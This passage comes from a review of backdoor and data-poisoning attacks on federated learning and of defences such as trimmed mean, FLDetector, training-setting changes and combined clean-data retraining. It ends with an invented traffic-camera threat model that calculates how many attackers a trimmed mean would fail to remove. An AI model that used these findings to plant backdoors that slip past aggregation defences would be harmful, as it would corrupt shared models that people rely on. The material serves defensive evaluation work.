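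They then re-tested three defences, mostly with 20% of devices malicious. Under attack, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% under one. A stronger attack that adapts to the data reduced accuracy to 51% at α = 0.1.

The way experimenters divided the data also affected the result. A common alternative to the Dirichlet method sorts devices into groups and gives all devices in a group similar data. With this division, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the first attack fell only from 84% to 75% between the mildest and strongest skew. Malicious updates stood out more because each honest device had others with similar data.

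FLDetector predicts each device's next update from its past ones and removes devices whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It identified every malicious device on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for large populations because devices take part too rarely to build a history. They also consider FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates, unsuitable for large populations. FedRecover required about 200 GB of storage even for a small MNIST experiment.

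Their largest test used posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. An attack by 20% of the users did serious damage, but an attack by less than 2% had no effect, even under plain averaging. At 2%, a round includes one attacker on average, so this result must depend on the attackers sending updates of moderate size.

### Training settings as a defence

Honest devices' training settings affect how well backdoors work. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined 15 papers on attacks and found that these settings were often arbitrary. In the published experiment on A3FL, for example, the honest devices' learning rate, the size of each training step, dropped sharply when the attack began. With a constant, higher rate, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to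 79%, although main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

Lachnit and Karame tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, ten per round, 10% of them malicious and α = 0.9. Raising the number of passes honest devices made over their data from 2 to 20 lowered the highest attack success rate by 13 points for A3FL and by 27 to 62 points for the other three. The extra training makes honest updates larger, which reduces the attackers' relative influence and overwrites the backdoor sooner.

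The recommended settings are ten passes in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.15 that falls slowly. When these settings were the only defence and the attackers adapted their own settings, A3FL's success rate during the attack fell by only 10.3 points, but its lifespan fell by 98.6%. Main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Under FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to devices with very similar updates, the backdoor lasted eight rounds instead of 994.

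The new settings made the total number of passes about 3.3 times as high, although Lachnit and Karame argue that the settings add little or no computation overall. They base this on the model reaching 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, but each selected device made ten passes per round instead of two. Fast phones might manage ten passes easily, but slow ones would be more likely to miss deadlines.

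An operator might instead let each device choose settings that suit it. When Lachnit and Karame had every device choose its settings at random, accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six runs. The devices differed in learning rate, momentum and other settings as well as in the number of training passes, so the test does not show that unequal numbers of passes alone would keep accuracy this low.

### Combining two kinds of defence

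*Hammer and Anvil* argues that single defences are weak because each works well only when malicious updates lie within a certain range of distances from honest ones. Filters and robust rules work best against large deviations, while further training on clean data works best against small ones, because it can erase a weak backdoor without changing the rest of the model much. An attacker facing only one kind of defence can choose a deviation which that defence handles badly. Combining both kinds narrows the range of deviations an attacker can exploit, and eliminates it if the ranges the two defences cover overlap.

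The combined defence first applies a rule such as Krum or FLAME, then trains the shared model further on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set. This further training varies the learning rate and limits the size of each gradient to keep the model stable.

The attacker in the tests knew the defence and every honest update. With similar data on 20 devices and no clean training, one attacker defeated Krum, two defeated FLAME and four defeated Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by several measures of distance. After the clean training, eight attackers reached success rates of only 27% against Krum, 14% against FLAME and 36% against Multi-Metrics. When the devices' data differed more (α = 0.5), the rates were 20%, 13% and 38%. With FLAME, the clean training lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

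The study counts a defence as successful if the backdoor works less than half the time, but a rate of 38% could still be serious in a real system. Norm bounding, the first step that best suits secure aggregation, did less well. Even with clean training added, backdoors from four attackers among 20 devices worked 68% of the time.

The theory also reduces a backdoor to one number, its distance from honest updates, but two backdoors at the same distance may not be equally easy to erase. Clean training on ordinary images would probably do little to erase a backdoor on rare inputs, and the tests of the combined defences did not include such a backdoor.

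### Which differences the tests cover

The five evaluations vary label skew and the malicious share much more than other differences:

| Evaluation | Devices | Differences in data | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLPoison | All in every round | None; α = 0.5 | 10% to 48% in one test |
| Khan and colleagues | 100 to 342,477 | α = 0.1 to 0.7; another artificial division; real users | Mostly 20%, less in the largest test |
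| *BackFed* | 100 and 3,550 in the main tests | α = 0.5; real writers | 10% |
| Lachnit and Karame | 100 | α = 0.9 | 10% |
| *Hammer and Anvil* | 20 | None; α = 0.5 | 5% to 40% |

None of these studies tests attacks on devices with different speeds, model sizes or radio links. *BackFed* includes a time limit for local training, but its main experiments do not use it to create stragglers. *Hammer and Anvil* assumes that all devices train the same kind of network. The random settings in Lachnit and Karame's side experiment come closest to testing unequal work. The Dirichlet division used by Khan and colleagues also gives devices unequal amounts of data, but no evaluation varies these amounts separately from label skew or tests falsely reported sample counts.

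The evidence on these other differences therefore comes mainly from developers' tests of their own defences, which usually vary one difference at a time. For example, FedReason's mixed-width tests had no attackers.

### A threat model for one deployment

A more complete evaluation would start from a particular system. Lachnit and Karame list the usual choices in a threat model, such as how the server selects devices, when the attack happens and what the attackers know. An evaluator should also state how the devices differ. The values below describe an invented network of traffic cameras that learn to recognize ten types of vehicle.

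| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Devices | 400 new cameras and 1,600 old ones |
| Selection | 100 at random in each of 1,000 rounds |
| Model | Full width on new cameras, half width on old ones |
| Local training | 300 steps on new cameras, 50 on old ones |
| Honest updates that arrive in time | 95% from new cameras, 70% from old ones |
| Data | 200 to 5,000 images per camera, each from one street |
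| Aggregation | Equal weights; the server sees individual updates |
| Clean data at the server | 1,000 labelled images from volunteers |
| Malicious devices | 20 compromised new cameras (1%); no fake ones |
| Attackers' control | Data, training software and uploads; their updates always arrive in time |
| Attackers' knowledge | The shared model and the defence, but not the honest updates |
| Attack | Cameras label vehicles with a yellow square "bus" |
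| Timing | Rounds 701 to 1,000, then 300 honest rounds |
| Measures | Accuracy and attack success for each type of camera, and the trigger's success on a clean model |
| Repetitions | Ten, with different random selections |

Each round includes one attacker on average, and 64% of rounds include at least one. About 74 honest updates arrive in time, 18 of them from new cameras. On average, attackers therefore account for about 1.3% of all updates, but about 5% of those that train the outer parameters, because only new cameras train the full model.

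The evaluator must also allow for rounds in which unusually many attackers take part. The chance that more than six do so in any of the 300 attack rounds is just under 1%, so a defence might reasonably plan for six. Six attackers would supply about 8% of all updates but 26% of those for the outer parameters. A trimmed mean that removes 10% of the values at each end would drop seven of about 76 at each end in the core, enough to remove all six malicious values. In the outer parameters, it would drop only two of about 23 at each end. At least two malicious values could then remain if the six were split evenly between the extremes, and four if they were all on one side.

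The evaluator could then repeat the test with the same number of attackers on old cameras, which cannot change the outer parameters directly. In another run, every camera could have the same model, workload and link. Comparing these runs would show how much of the attack's success comes from the differences between devices.
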